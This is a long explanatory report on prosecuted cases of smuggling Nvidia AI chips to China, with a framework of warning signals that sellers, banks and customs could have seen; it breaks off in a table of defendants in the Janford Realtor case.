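# Warning signs visible in prosecuted AI chip smuggling cases

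## How AI chips are diverted to China and what counts as a warning sign

AI chip smuggling means moving advanced computing chips, or machines built around them, to users who are barred from receiving them without an export licence. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200, which developers use to train and run AI models. The United States has required licences to send the most capable of these chips to China since October 2022. Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged people with getting such hardware to China anyway, or with lying to suppliers about who would use it. Smuggling of this kind is usually called diversion, meaning that goods go to a user or country other than the one declared, without the required licence.

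Prosecutors reconstruct these schemes afterwards, often using seized phones and bank records. Sellers, banks and customs officers have much less information while the goods can still be stopped. Court papers from the charged cases give some idea of how much was available to them, because they often show when a company was founded, who took delivery and where the money came from.

### From the chip maker to the data centre

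Nvidia designs its GPUs, and contract manufacturers, mostly in Asia, produce them. Server makers such as Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, build the GPUs into AI servers, each of which holds several GPUs, often eight, and is sold as one machine. At the time of sale, the server maker has a purchase order, the buyer's name and address, a serial number for each machine and usually some statement of who the end user is, the organisation that will run the hardware.

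Large customers buy directly from the maker, while others buy through a reseller, and each resale adds an invoice that the maker may never see. The maker can ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and where. But a pass-through buyer, a company that buys in its own name for a hidden customer, can give its correct name and address on the certificate and still misstate who will run the machines.

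Payments leave a separate trail of bank records. The seller's bank sees the payer's name, the sending bank and the amount, and the buyer's bank can also see where the buyer got the money. Neither bank normally sees the goods, but a bank that finances the shipment may know more because it can also hold the contract, the export documents and the end-use certificate.

A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, then collects the goods. Its files contain the pickup and delivery addresses, the packing list, the weight and the name of the consignee, the party listed on the shipping papers as the recipient. Sometimes the consignee is another forwarder, in which case the papers don't show who will run the machines. For an export from the United States, the exporter or its agent also files an electronic declaration in the government's Automated Export System. The declaration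 lists the parties, a description of the goods, their value, the destination country and either a licence or the reason none is needed.

That declaration covers only the server's departure from the United States. If the server later moves from Taiwan to Malaysia, customs services in both places may record it, but nobody files anything new in the United States. When one American company sells a server to another, nobody files an export declaration until someone ships it abroad.

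The data centre at the end of the supply chain should have delivery receipts, installation records and enough power to run the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs and enforces export controls, can conduct an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at their documented location. A location check, which uses software or hardware to estimate where a chip is running, could do part of this remotely.

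One indictment, in the Super Micro case, sets out an alleged route in full. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from the American manufacturer as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to the buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. On this account, the shipping papers could match the goods on every leg as far as Southeast Asia, but the statement about the end user, on which the manufacturer relied, was false from the start.

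### The licence rules and the gap in them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on advanced computing chips, and on computers containing them, on 7 October 2022. It widened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The changes took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023).

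The extension uses country groups, which are BIS's lettered lists of destinations. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The 2023 rule added licence requirements for groups D:1 and D:4, except for countries also in the more trusted groups A:5 and A:6. In *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the law firm Kelley Drye attributed the addition to the heightened risk of diversion to China and gave the United Arab Emirates as an example. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not in D:1, D:4 or D:5.

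This is why so many of the charged shipments needed no licence for the destination on their papers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that in a Los Angeles case, the labels named Malaysia or Singapore and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left. Prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time. An exporter who knew that the servers would continue to China still needed a licence, regardless of the label. But an exporter who declared Malaysia did not apply for one, so BIS had no file on the end user to examine before departure, and any checking of the customer was left to the seller.

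In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes this as a return to the position of December 2024, which allowed sales to many countries and placed strict controls on China and groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rules for Chinese companies operating abroad were less clear. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the May 2025 announcement as an opening for these companies. The Commerce Department moved to close it in 2026 with guidance that it would enforce licence requirements on firms headquartered in China wherever they were located. For shipments made between the announcement and the guidance, a Chinese parent company is weaker evidence of an offence than a Chinese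 delivery address.

Some trade with China itself became lawful. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) recounts that on 8 December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally changed its policy on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such license applications, but it began judging them case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The newer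 B200 is over the limit.

Applicants must also certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay deliveries to American customers, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the goods before export. The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Goods sent on to China from a third country remained subject to the presumption of refusal, so the relaxation did not legalise the routes through Southeast Asia.

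Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to congressional figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Approval does not guarantee delivery, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them. Even so, a Chinese payer on an H200 order in 2026 may be a licensed customer, which was much less likely in 2024.

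The most recent change closes part of the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The shipments in the charged cases all predate the rule. It would not have stopped an American pass-through buyer from purchasing chips inside the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export, but the later shipment to Malaysia would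 now need a licence.

The same rule also covers rentals of computing time, which people easily confuse with diversion. A Chinese company can rent time on servers that stay in Malaysia, the location given in their papers, so Chinese use of a server doesn't prove that the server went to China. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Earlier controls covered such rentals only in narrower circumstances, such as when the supplier knew that the resulting model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

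### The red flags that sellers and banks had in writing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its main list of warning signs for this trade, eleven red flags, on 13 May 2025 in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. One is a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another is a customer that did but whose purchases rose significantly afterwards. Other red flags include a residential address combined with an order too big for personal use, little or no online presence, and an English website that differs suspiciously from the version in another language. The list also includes cases where the reported end user turns out to be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, or where the customer's address is close to that of a party on a US restricted list.

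Other flags apply to the transaction. The installation address may be unknown, or the seller may be unable to establish where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. The final consignee may be a freight forwarder, a mail centre or another business with no use for a large number of servers. The purchaser may be in a country to which exports need a licence. A data centre may be unable to confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers, or a cloud provider may be unable to confirm that its users are not Chinese companies.

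The Bureau of Industry and Security also recommends that sellers check the customer's date of incorporation and owners, compare the order with the customer's line of business, and obtain an end-user certificate and the installation address. Sellers should ask the data centre for a written statement that the end user may operate there, and preferably visit the site or send an independent auditor. Sites above 10 megawatts, enough for very roughly a thousand eight-GPU servers, deserve more scrutiny. These are recommendations, but ignoring them carries a legal risk, because exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

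Some of the flags are very broad. For example, many honest buyers had received no advanced chips before October 2022, because commercial demand for AI hardware took off after late 2022. The usefulness of such a flag depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all shipments that are diverted, and nobody has published a reliable figure for it.

Banks use an older list of warning signs, which the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions, issued jointly with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in November 2023 (*FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2023). The notice covers evasion of export controls in general, but it names AI chips and GPUs among the goods to watch. Several of its warning signs also appear in the later BIS guidance: no web presence, goods that do not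 fit the purchaser's business, and a logistics or trading company listed as the consignee. Others concern payment. A customer may pay far above the market price, or a payment due from a country of concern may arrive at the last minute through a different country or company. Payments may come from firms at transshipment points. A letter of credit may name the issuing bank as consignee while the invoice omits the real end user.

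A bank that suspects evasion must file a suspicious activity report, and the notice supplies a keyword so that investigators can find such reports. It also warns that "no single financial red flag is necessarily indicative of illicit or suspicious activity". FinCEN's index, *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, listed nothing specific to AI chips as of June 2026. The law forbids banks to disclose their reports, so court papers rarely reveal whether a bank filed one. A case file that mentions no report therefore does not show that the bank missed anything.

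A fair judgment of the sellers depends on what guidance was available when they shipped. A company that shipped servers in early 2024 did not yet have the eleven chip-specific flags, but it had BIS's general advice on knowing one's customer and could have read the notice to banks.

### Ten signals for comparing the cases

The two published lists overlap, and neither covers everything prosecutors describe. A shorter list of ten signals makes it possible to compare cases. Three concern the customer, three the shipment and three the payment. The tenth can appear only after delivery.

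| No. | Signal | It is present when | Who would normally hold the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer founded, or new to AI hardware, since October 2022 | The registration date or the first purchase falls after the first controls | Company register, seller |
| 2 | Business or premises that do not fit the order | The buyer's trade or address gives no reason to need AI servers in that quantity | Seller, public sources |
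| 3 | End user that cannot be verified or has undisclosed Chinese ties | Nobody independent can confirm the named user, or the papers omit a Chinese owner or customer | Seller, company registers |
| 4 | Delivery to a forwarder or trading firm in a transit country | The consignee moves or trades goods and does not run them | Seller, forwarder, customs |
| 5 | Description, label or packaging that hides the goods | Papers or boxes identify the contents as something else, or do not identify them | Forwarder, warehouse, customs |
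| 6 | A surge in orders, or a rush before a rule change | Orders jump well above the buyer's earlier level, or the buyer presses for delivery before a known date | Seller |
| 7 | Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | A third company or person sends the money | Seller, seller's bank |
| 8 | Money from mainland China or Hong Kong | The funds start there, directly or one step back | Banks, sometimes the seller |
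| 9 | Sums beyond the buyer's known means | The order far exceeds the buyer's revenue, capital or past account activity | Buyer's bank, seller's credit staff |
| 10 | Goods not installed, not open to inspection or not answering a location check | The machines are missing, access is refused, or the chip gives no credible location | Data centre, seller, BIS |

Signals 1 to 4 and the surge in orders in signal 6 come almost directly from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance. The payment signals are further from the published wording, because FinCEN and BIS list rerouted payments and payments from transshipment points, but not every third-party payer or payment from Hong Kong. Both are ordinary in Asian trade, where companies in the same group pay one another's bills and many honest electronics distributors keep accounts in Hong Kong. It is also common for a freight forwarder to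 be the consignee. The signals differ considerably in strength, so counting them is only a first step towards a single risk score for each buyer or shipment.

### When a signal was visible, and to whom

A fact can be damning in an indictment even if nobody who might have acted on it could see it at the time. Assessing each signal therefore requires knowing when somebody recorded it, who held the record, and whether it surfaced only after investigators searched phones or offices. A signal was visible beforehand if someone other than the accused had recorded it before the shipment, or the next one, left.

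A company's founding date can count as a warning sign because it is in a public register from the first day. Messages between conspirators don't count if outsiders had no way to read them. In the New York case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the defendants used encrypted applications to discuss where in China the servers should go, and no bank or customs officer could have read those messages. Changed labels are harder to classify. If a worker swaps them inside a private warehouse, the forwarder who collects the boxes sees only the new ones. An outsider could then have noticed the change only if the new description was odd in itself or somebody opened a crate.

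The phrase "other than the accused" matters most when prosecutors charge a seller's own staff. A sales executive's alleged knowledge counts as visible to the company only if it also reached a compliance officer or an order file that honest colleagues could check. Signal 10 cannot prevent the first shipment from being diverted, and its usefulness depends on whether the buyer was still placing orders when someone noticed that the machines were missing.

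A company may also hold a record without having read or understood it. The seller may know that a third company paid, the bank may know that the third company had received the same sum from Hong Kong a day earlier, and the forwarder may know that the delivery address was a storage unit. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, and normally nobody puts the three together.

Court papers are an uneven source of evidence on warning signs. Prosecutors write them to establish an offence and have little reason to describe the checks a seller made or the facts that looked normal. A warning sign may therefore have been present even if the papers do not mention it. The papers also cover only cases in which somebody was caught, so they may well over-represent clumsy buyers.

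### Complaints, indictments, pleas and convictions

Most of what the public knows about these shipments comes from prosecutors, in documents that carry very different weight. An American federal case often opens with a complaint, an investigator's sworn statement that a judge reads to decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime. An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that applies the same low standard after hearing evidence from the prosecution alone. If a defendant waives the grand jury, the prosecutor can file the charge directly in a document called an information. Taiwan and Singapore have no grand juries, so prosecutors there bring the charges themselves. None of these documents proves the charges, and the New York prosecutors describe those in their own indictment as "merely accusations".

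A guilty plea is much stronger evidence because the defendant admits the offence in court and usually agrees to a written account of the facts. But the admission covers only the counts in the plea and binds only that defendant. A conviction at trial means that a jury, or a judge sitting without one, found every element of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt. It does not mean that every allegation in the indictment was proved, and an appeal court can overturn the conviction.

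Defendants in the same case can be at different legal stages. In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Axios reported that December that two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were facing charges over the same alleged network. In the New York case, the broker Willy Sun signed a plea agreement on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say the third defendant, Steven Chang, remains at large. Sun's admissions are evidence about the scheme, but they do not establish Liaw's or Chang's guilt.

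A signal can be well established even when the charge it relates to is not. If a jury acquits a buyer, the date the buyer registered its company is still a fact, though the claim that its servers reached China can no longer be treated as one. An acquitted buyer that showed six of the ten signals would be worth knowing about, because it might show how an honest purchase can look suspicious.

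## Two Los Angeles resellers, ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles have charged three people connected with two small computer companies in the San Gabriel Valley, east of the city. ALX Solutions operated from El Monte and Earthmade Computer from City of Industry. Prosecutors allege that both companies bought AI hardware in the United States, shipped it to Malaysia and Singapore, and had it sent on to China without a licence. No guilty plea or court finding is publicly known in either case. ALX was much smaller than Earthmade but left more warning signs.

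### ALX Solutions and its missing customer

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28 when they were arrested, held two of the three posts at ALX. According to PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation*, Geng handled the finances, Yang was the secretary, and the authorities had not named the chief executive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, which summarises the complaint and its affidavit, says ALX was founded shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chips. Prosecutors say the illegal exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, which would be nearly the company's whole existence.

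The founding date (signal 1) was public from the start, but it was weak evidence on its own because many honest buyers were also new to AI hardware.

Karen Freifeld of Reuters reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro from August 2023 or earlier until July 2024, and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan. Super Micro therefore knew that the goods were going abroad, even though it was selling to a Californian company. Prosecutors also accuse Geng and Yang of exporting GeForce RTX 4090 cards, which people mostly buy for gaming computers but which also need a licence for export to China.

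A 2023 invoice for $28,453,855 named a company in Singapore as the customer, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. American export control officers in Singapore could not confirm that the shipment had arrived, and the company did not exist at the address given. This is about as clear an example as a seller could encounter of signal 3, an end user that nobody independent can confirm.

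The Sun does not say when the officers made their check. If they made it in 2023 or early 2024, a US government office knew of a missing customer while ALX was still buying H100s. A check made after investigators had already focused on ALX would have helped build the case but could not have stopped the earlier shipments. Either way, someone could have discovered the false address sooner. The customer was presumably already missing from it on the date of the invoice, and a visit or a search of Singapore's company register might have been enough to show this.

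### Twenty-one shipments to forwarders

Investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites. They found a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones that went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The records existed before anyone searched ALX's office, and the US government already held the export filings.

A single filing that lists a forwarder in Singapore is weak evidence of smuggling, but twenty-one such filings from a three-person exporter of advanced chips deserve more attention, particularly if none lists a business that could run the hardware. An analyst could have seen most of this pattern by the middle of 2024 using only the filings and the consignees' websites.

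The filings also fit poorly with what ALX told its supplier, Super Micro. ALX declared end users in Singapore and Japan, but the shipments prosecutors describe went to Singapore and Malaysia. There may have been other shipments to Japan, or a forwarder in Malaysia may have had instructions to send goods there. Even so, anyone comparing Super Micro's order file with the government's export data would have had reason to ask why goods for Japan were going to Malaysia. But Super Micro could not see the export data, and the government would not normally have had the order file.

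Prosecutors say that the December 2024 shipment carried a false label. Their release is confusing on this point, saying that the label indicated GPUs "subject to federal laws and regulations" when the shipment "in fact" contained GPUs that required a licence for China. This most likely means that the label described less restricted goods than the ones inside. The false label is signal 5, but outsiders could have detected it only by opening the boxes or comparing the label with ALX's purchases. Prosecutors do not explain in the release how investigators learned what was inside.

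At that time, advanced GPUs needed no licence for Malaysia or Singapore, so an accurate label would not have blocked the shipment on paper. If the allegation is right, the false label reduced the chance that somebody would look at the shipment closely.

### Who paid ALX

Apart from people's messages, the payments are the strongest evidence in the ALX case. The Justice Department says ALX received no payments from the companies to which it supposedly exported the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one mainland company in January 2024. ALX therefore shows signal 7, a payer who is neither buyer nor consignee, and signal 8, money from Hong Kong or the mainland.

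A freight forwarder normally does not pay for the goods it receives. It charges a fee for moving them, and its customer pays the seller. A bank that flagged every mismatch between payer and consignee would therefore flag much of the ordinary freight trade. It is more useful to compare the payer with the declared end user. If a data centre in Singapore had really bought ALX's chips, the money should have come from that data centre, its parent or its lender. ALX had named end users in Singapore and Japan, but the payers were in Hong Kong and China.

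That could also have an innocent explanation, if a Chinese group was paying for its Singapore subsidiary. But the seller would then be dealing with a Chinese-owned end user, and the order papers should show that. The explanation is also less plausible when several payers send money for goods that go to several unrelated forwarders. Repetition alone is weaker evidence, because a customer that pays through an affiliate once will probably do so every time.

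Different parties held the facts needed for this comparison. ALX's bank could see the payers, the carriers and the government could see the consignees, and Super Micro had the declared end users. The bank was in the best position to ask ALX where the goods for the $1 million payment were going. An exporter with a lawful Chinese customer could have answered "China" and produced a licence or explained why the goods did not need one. ALX would have had to name Singapore or Malaysia, or admit to an export that required a licence.

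The bank also had guidance, since FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued the joint notice two months before the payment arrived. It is unknown whether the bank asked any questions or filed a report.

### What investigators learned only from the phones

Around the end of July 2025, agents searched ALX's office and seized Geng's and Yang's phones. The Justice Department says the agents found messages between the two about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade American export law. These messages may matter more at a trial than all the shipping papers, because the government has to prove that the defendants acted wilfully, and a bank transfer from Hong Kong doesn't show what its recipient knew.

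The messages were private, so they don't count as warning signs. The remaining signs are the founding date, the non-existent customer, the series of forwarders and the payments from China. Other parties had all of these in their records by January 2024, except the later shipments and perhaps the result of the officers' check. An outsider with those records would have had good reason to hold the next shipment and ask questions, though probably not enough evidence to prove a crime.

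### Earthmade Computer and the servers for Kuala Lumpur

Greg Lui, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, owns Earthmade Computer. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 and agents arrested him two days later. The three counts are conspiracy to violate export control law, smuggling goods out of the United States and conspiracy to commit money laundering. He is accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that the servers contained Nvidia components.

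*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA, gives the fullest account of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others used Earthmade to buy the servers, and gave American manufacturers documents that falsely named users and destinations for which no licence was required. They allege the servers went first to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and then to China.

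The indictment describes one order at each of these stages. In January 2024, Lui allegedly sent a manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. He and a co-conspirator then arranged to ship the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list indicated that they contained GPUs that could not go to China without a licence. In March 2024, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

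Prosecutors presumably see the packing list as evidence that Lui knew what he was shipping, but it is a weak warning sign because it described the goods accurately. A forwarder or customs officer who read it would have seen expensive, controlled servers going to a country that required no licence for them, like many lawful shipments that year. ALX's December 2024 shipment allegedly had a false description, so a system that searched only for suspicious labels might have caught ALX and missed Earthmade.

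The email is more unusual because the co-conspirator told an official outside the alleged conspiracy, only about two months after the order, that the servers had reached a Chinese buyer. The official may have asked where the servers were, but it is unclear from the published accounts why the co-conspirator wrote or whether anyone in Malaysia told the United States. Earthmade was still receiving money from the alleged scheme in October 2024. If the payments came in evenly, about $120 million arrived after March.

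The prosecutors' case and the officials' public remarks differ on who bought the technology. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI assistant director says Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to "the Chinese government". According to press reports, the email about the 27 servers refers only to a China-based buyer. The government may have further evidence about the final users, but that email alone does not show that they were part of the Chinese state.

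### The $176 million from Malaysia

Earthmade received more than $176 million from two companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Both MyNewsLA and Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, attribute the figure to the indictment. It is compatible with the $300 million total for the servers because it covers only ten months and two payers, and the rest may have come at other times or from other companies.

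These payments looked less suspicious than ALX's in one way, because the money came from Malaysia, where the goods and probably the invoices were sent. Neither report mentions funds from Hong Kong or mainland China, so a bank that screened for those places would have had no reason to stop the transfers. The money may have started in China and passed through Malaysia, but only the Malaysian companies' own banks could have seen that.

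The payers' line of business was odd. Kovar describes both as shipping companies, while MyNewsLA says only that they were involved in the shipments. If they were shipping companies, they were paying for cargo that such companies are normally paid to carry. A shipping company has no obvious use for $176 million of AI servers, so it was probably passing on somebody else's money. Earthmade's bank could have noticed this from the payers' names and the amounts, without seeing any shipping documents.

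Under American law, a person can commit money laundering by sending even lawfully obtained money into the United States to promote certain crimes. That may be why prosecutors added the money laundering count, although the press accounts don't give their legal theory. If so, the transfers from Malaysia would be part of an alleged offence as well as evidence of the smuggling.

### Dating the signals

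The table applies the ten signals to both companies and gives, where possible, the earliest date and the outsider who held the record. "Not known" means the public record doesn't contain the information.

| Signal | ALX Solutions | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New since October 2022 | Yes: late 2022, company register | Not known |
| 2. Business does not fit the order | Partly: 2023, Super Micro knew its customer's size or could have asked | Weak: the company openly sold servers |
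| 3. End user cannot be verified | Yes: 2023, whoever held the $28.5 million invoice; later, US officers in Singapore | Alleged false papers: 2023–2024, manufacturers |
| 4. Delivery to a forwarder or trader | Yes: at least 21 shipments by December 2024, export filings | Likely: 2024, carriers and customs |
| 5. Misleading description | Yes: December 2024, carrier and customs | No, for the 27 servers |
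| 6. Surge or rush | Likely: 2023, sellers | Possible: 2024, but earlier sales are not known |
| 7. Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | Yes: by January 2024, bank and export filings together | Unclear: the payers took part in the shipments |
| 8. Money from Hong Kong or mainland China | Yes: by January 2024, ALX's bank | Not reported |
| 9. Sums beyond known means | Likely: 2023, sellers and bank | Likely: 2024, Earthmade's bank |
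| 10. Goods missing or closed to inspection | Yes: date of the failed check not public, US officers | Yes: March 2024, Malaysian official |

ALX clearly shows seven of the ten signals. Earthmade clearly shows only the last, plus the allegedly false end-user papers, which a manufacturer could have recognised only by checking them. The sources may explain part of the difference. The ALX affidavit had to explain to a judge why agents suspected the company, whereas an indictment can just state the charges. Earthmade may also have looked more like an ordinary business.

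### Size and growth

Prosecutors value ALX's alleged exports in the tens of millions of dollars over almost three years. Earthmade's were at least three times as large. The order for 27 servers averaged about $281,000 per server. At that price, $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers, or about 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. Earthmade took in an average of $17.6 million a month during the ten months for which payments are public.

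The published figures for ALX are harder to reconcile. At the same price per machine, 200 H100s in eight-GPU servers would cost about $7 million, but the single invoice from 2023 was for $28.5 million. It may have covered other hardware, or the count of "more than 200" may leave out some purchases. Either way, ALX had three named posts and was at most a little over a year old, so its seller and its bank both had reason to ask who was financing the order.

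Growth is a less reliable warning sign for Earthmade because there is no public figure for its sales before 2023. Kovar found a website that offered a wide range of Super Micro servers, one Dell model and several Nvidia products. When the magazine telephoned, a recording asked callers to leave a message for "Greg". This suggests a very small business, but the call came after the arrest and is poor evidence of the company's size in 2024. The website's product list doesn't show who made the servers in the case, and the Justice Department has not named the manufacturer.

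A supplier would probably have found ALX's orders stranger than Earthmade's. Resellers buy hardware for other people, so a large order may only mean that the reseller has found a large customer. Comparing the order with the final customer's needs is more useful, but a false end-user statement can defeat that check unless the supplier contacts the customer independently.

### What others could have seen by the third shipment

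The date of the third shipment is not public in either case, so the answer depends partly on which records existed by then. In the ALX case, Super Micro would have been dealing with a customer that was less than a year old when its known purchases began in August 2023, and would have had declarations of end users in other countries. If the $28.5 million invoice was among the early orders, the seller's easiest check was whether the Singapore company was at its address. A failed check would have justified holding the order, even without the bank records.

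ALX's bank would have seen a new company receiving money from Hong Kong and China and presumably paying it out to hardware suppliers. After three such payments, the bank could not have told ALX from an honest electronics exporter without asking what ALX was selling and where it shipped the goods. With the answers, the bank could have compared the payers with the export papers by the third shipment, if the payments from China had started by then. The only payment from China with a published date is from January 2024.

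Earthmade's bank could have seen more by itself. If the $176 million had arrived in, for illustration, fifty equal payments, the third would have taken the total past $10 million, all of it from two Malaysian shipping companies. Such payments are legal, but the bank could reasonably have asked why shipping companies were buying so much hardware. The manufacturers would have seen a reseller with a plausible business and end users in countries where exports needed no licence. Unless they contacted those end users, they might have noticed nothing wrong even after thirty orders.

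### The defendants' replies and the state of the cases

Agents arrested Yang on 2 August 2025, Geng surrendered the same day, and the Justice Department announced the charges on 5 August, as Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) also reports. Each faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled Yang's detention hearing for 12 August. Neither entered a plea at their first court appearance, and neither is known to have responded publicly to the allegations.

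That August, Geng and Yang had only appeared before the magistrate judge on a complaint, although The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* described them as already on trial. The last step listed in the Justice Department's announcement is an arraignment scheduled for 11 September 2025. The department updated the page that November but did not add an outcome.

Nvidia told reporters that it sells only to known partners, that all its sales comply with US export law and that diverted products receive no service, support or updates. Super Micro said it follows export regulations strictly and was cooperating with the authorities. In the statements The Decoder reports, neither hardware maker explained what checks anyone made on ALX's customer in Singapore.

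No known ruling excludes key evidence in the ALX case. The evidence dispute that drew attention in June 2026 was about disclosure and arose in the Houston prosecution, where Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to give the defence internal White House communications about chip sales to China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew that demand on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Defence lawyers in Los Angeles could seek similar records, but the alleged exports by both ALX and Earthmade ended before President Trump announced the policy change in December 2025.

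Lui's case is at a much earlier stage. The Justice Department expected his arraignment on the afternoon of his arrest, while MyNewsLA expected it the next day. No plea by Lui is publicly known. He faces up to 20 years in prison on each conspiracy count and 10 on the smuggling count. Kovar asked Lui and Earthmade for comment, but the article of 2 October 2026 contains no reply from either.

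## Janford Realtor, the Florida property company that bought GPUs

Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, was named like a property company, whereas ALX and Earthmade presented themselves as computer businesses. Federal prosecutors allege that Janford never took part in a property deal and was a front for buying Nvidia GPUs and sending them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. On 19 November 2025, a federal court in Florida unsealed an indictment of four men over conduct from September 2023 to November 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they completed two exports, and law enforcement disrupted two more. News reports up to late November 2026 mention no guilty plea or verdict, so this account of the men's conduct rests on allegations.

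### The four defendants

Hon Ning Ho (also known as Mathew Ho) and Cham Li (also known as Tony Li) allegedly owned and controlled Janford. Ho was its registered agent, who receives official papers for the company, and Li was a manager, according to The Verge's *Feds charge four with illegally smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China*, which quotes the indictment. Jing Chen, who lived in Tampa on a student visa, allegedly helped them find customers in China. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that the three placed the orders through Janford and a second American company, unnamed in the indictment.

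Brian Raymond, of Huntsville, Alabama, allegedly supplied chips. Prosecutors describe him as the chief executive and sole owner of a licensed distributor of Nvidia GPUs, which they call only "U.S. Company 1". On LinkedIn, Raymond said he ran Bitworks, which he described as a certified Nvidia cloud partner. Nine days before the court unsealed the indictment, Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia, listed him as its chief technology officer (Brodkin, 2025, *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*). Corvex later said that he had been a consultant, that it had withdrawn its job offer and that it had no part in the alleged conduct. Anyone who looked up Raymond before November 2025 would probably have found his background reassuring.

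All four face one count of conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the main American export control law, and one of conspiracy to launder money. The other counts vary by defendant.

| Defendant | Alleged part | ECRA violations | Smuggling | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | Co-owner of Janford, buyer | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Brian Raymond | Supplier | 2 | 1 | 7 |
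| Cham Li | Co-owner of Janford, found customers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
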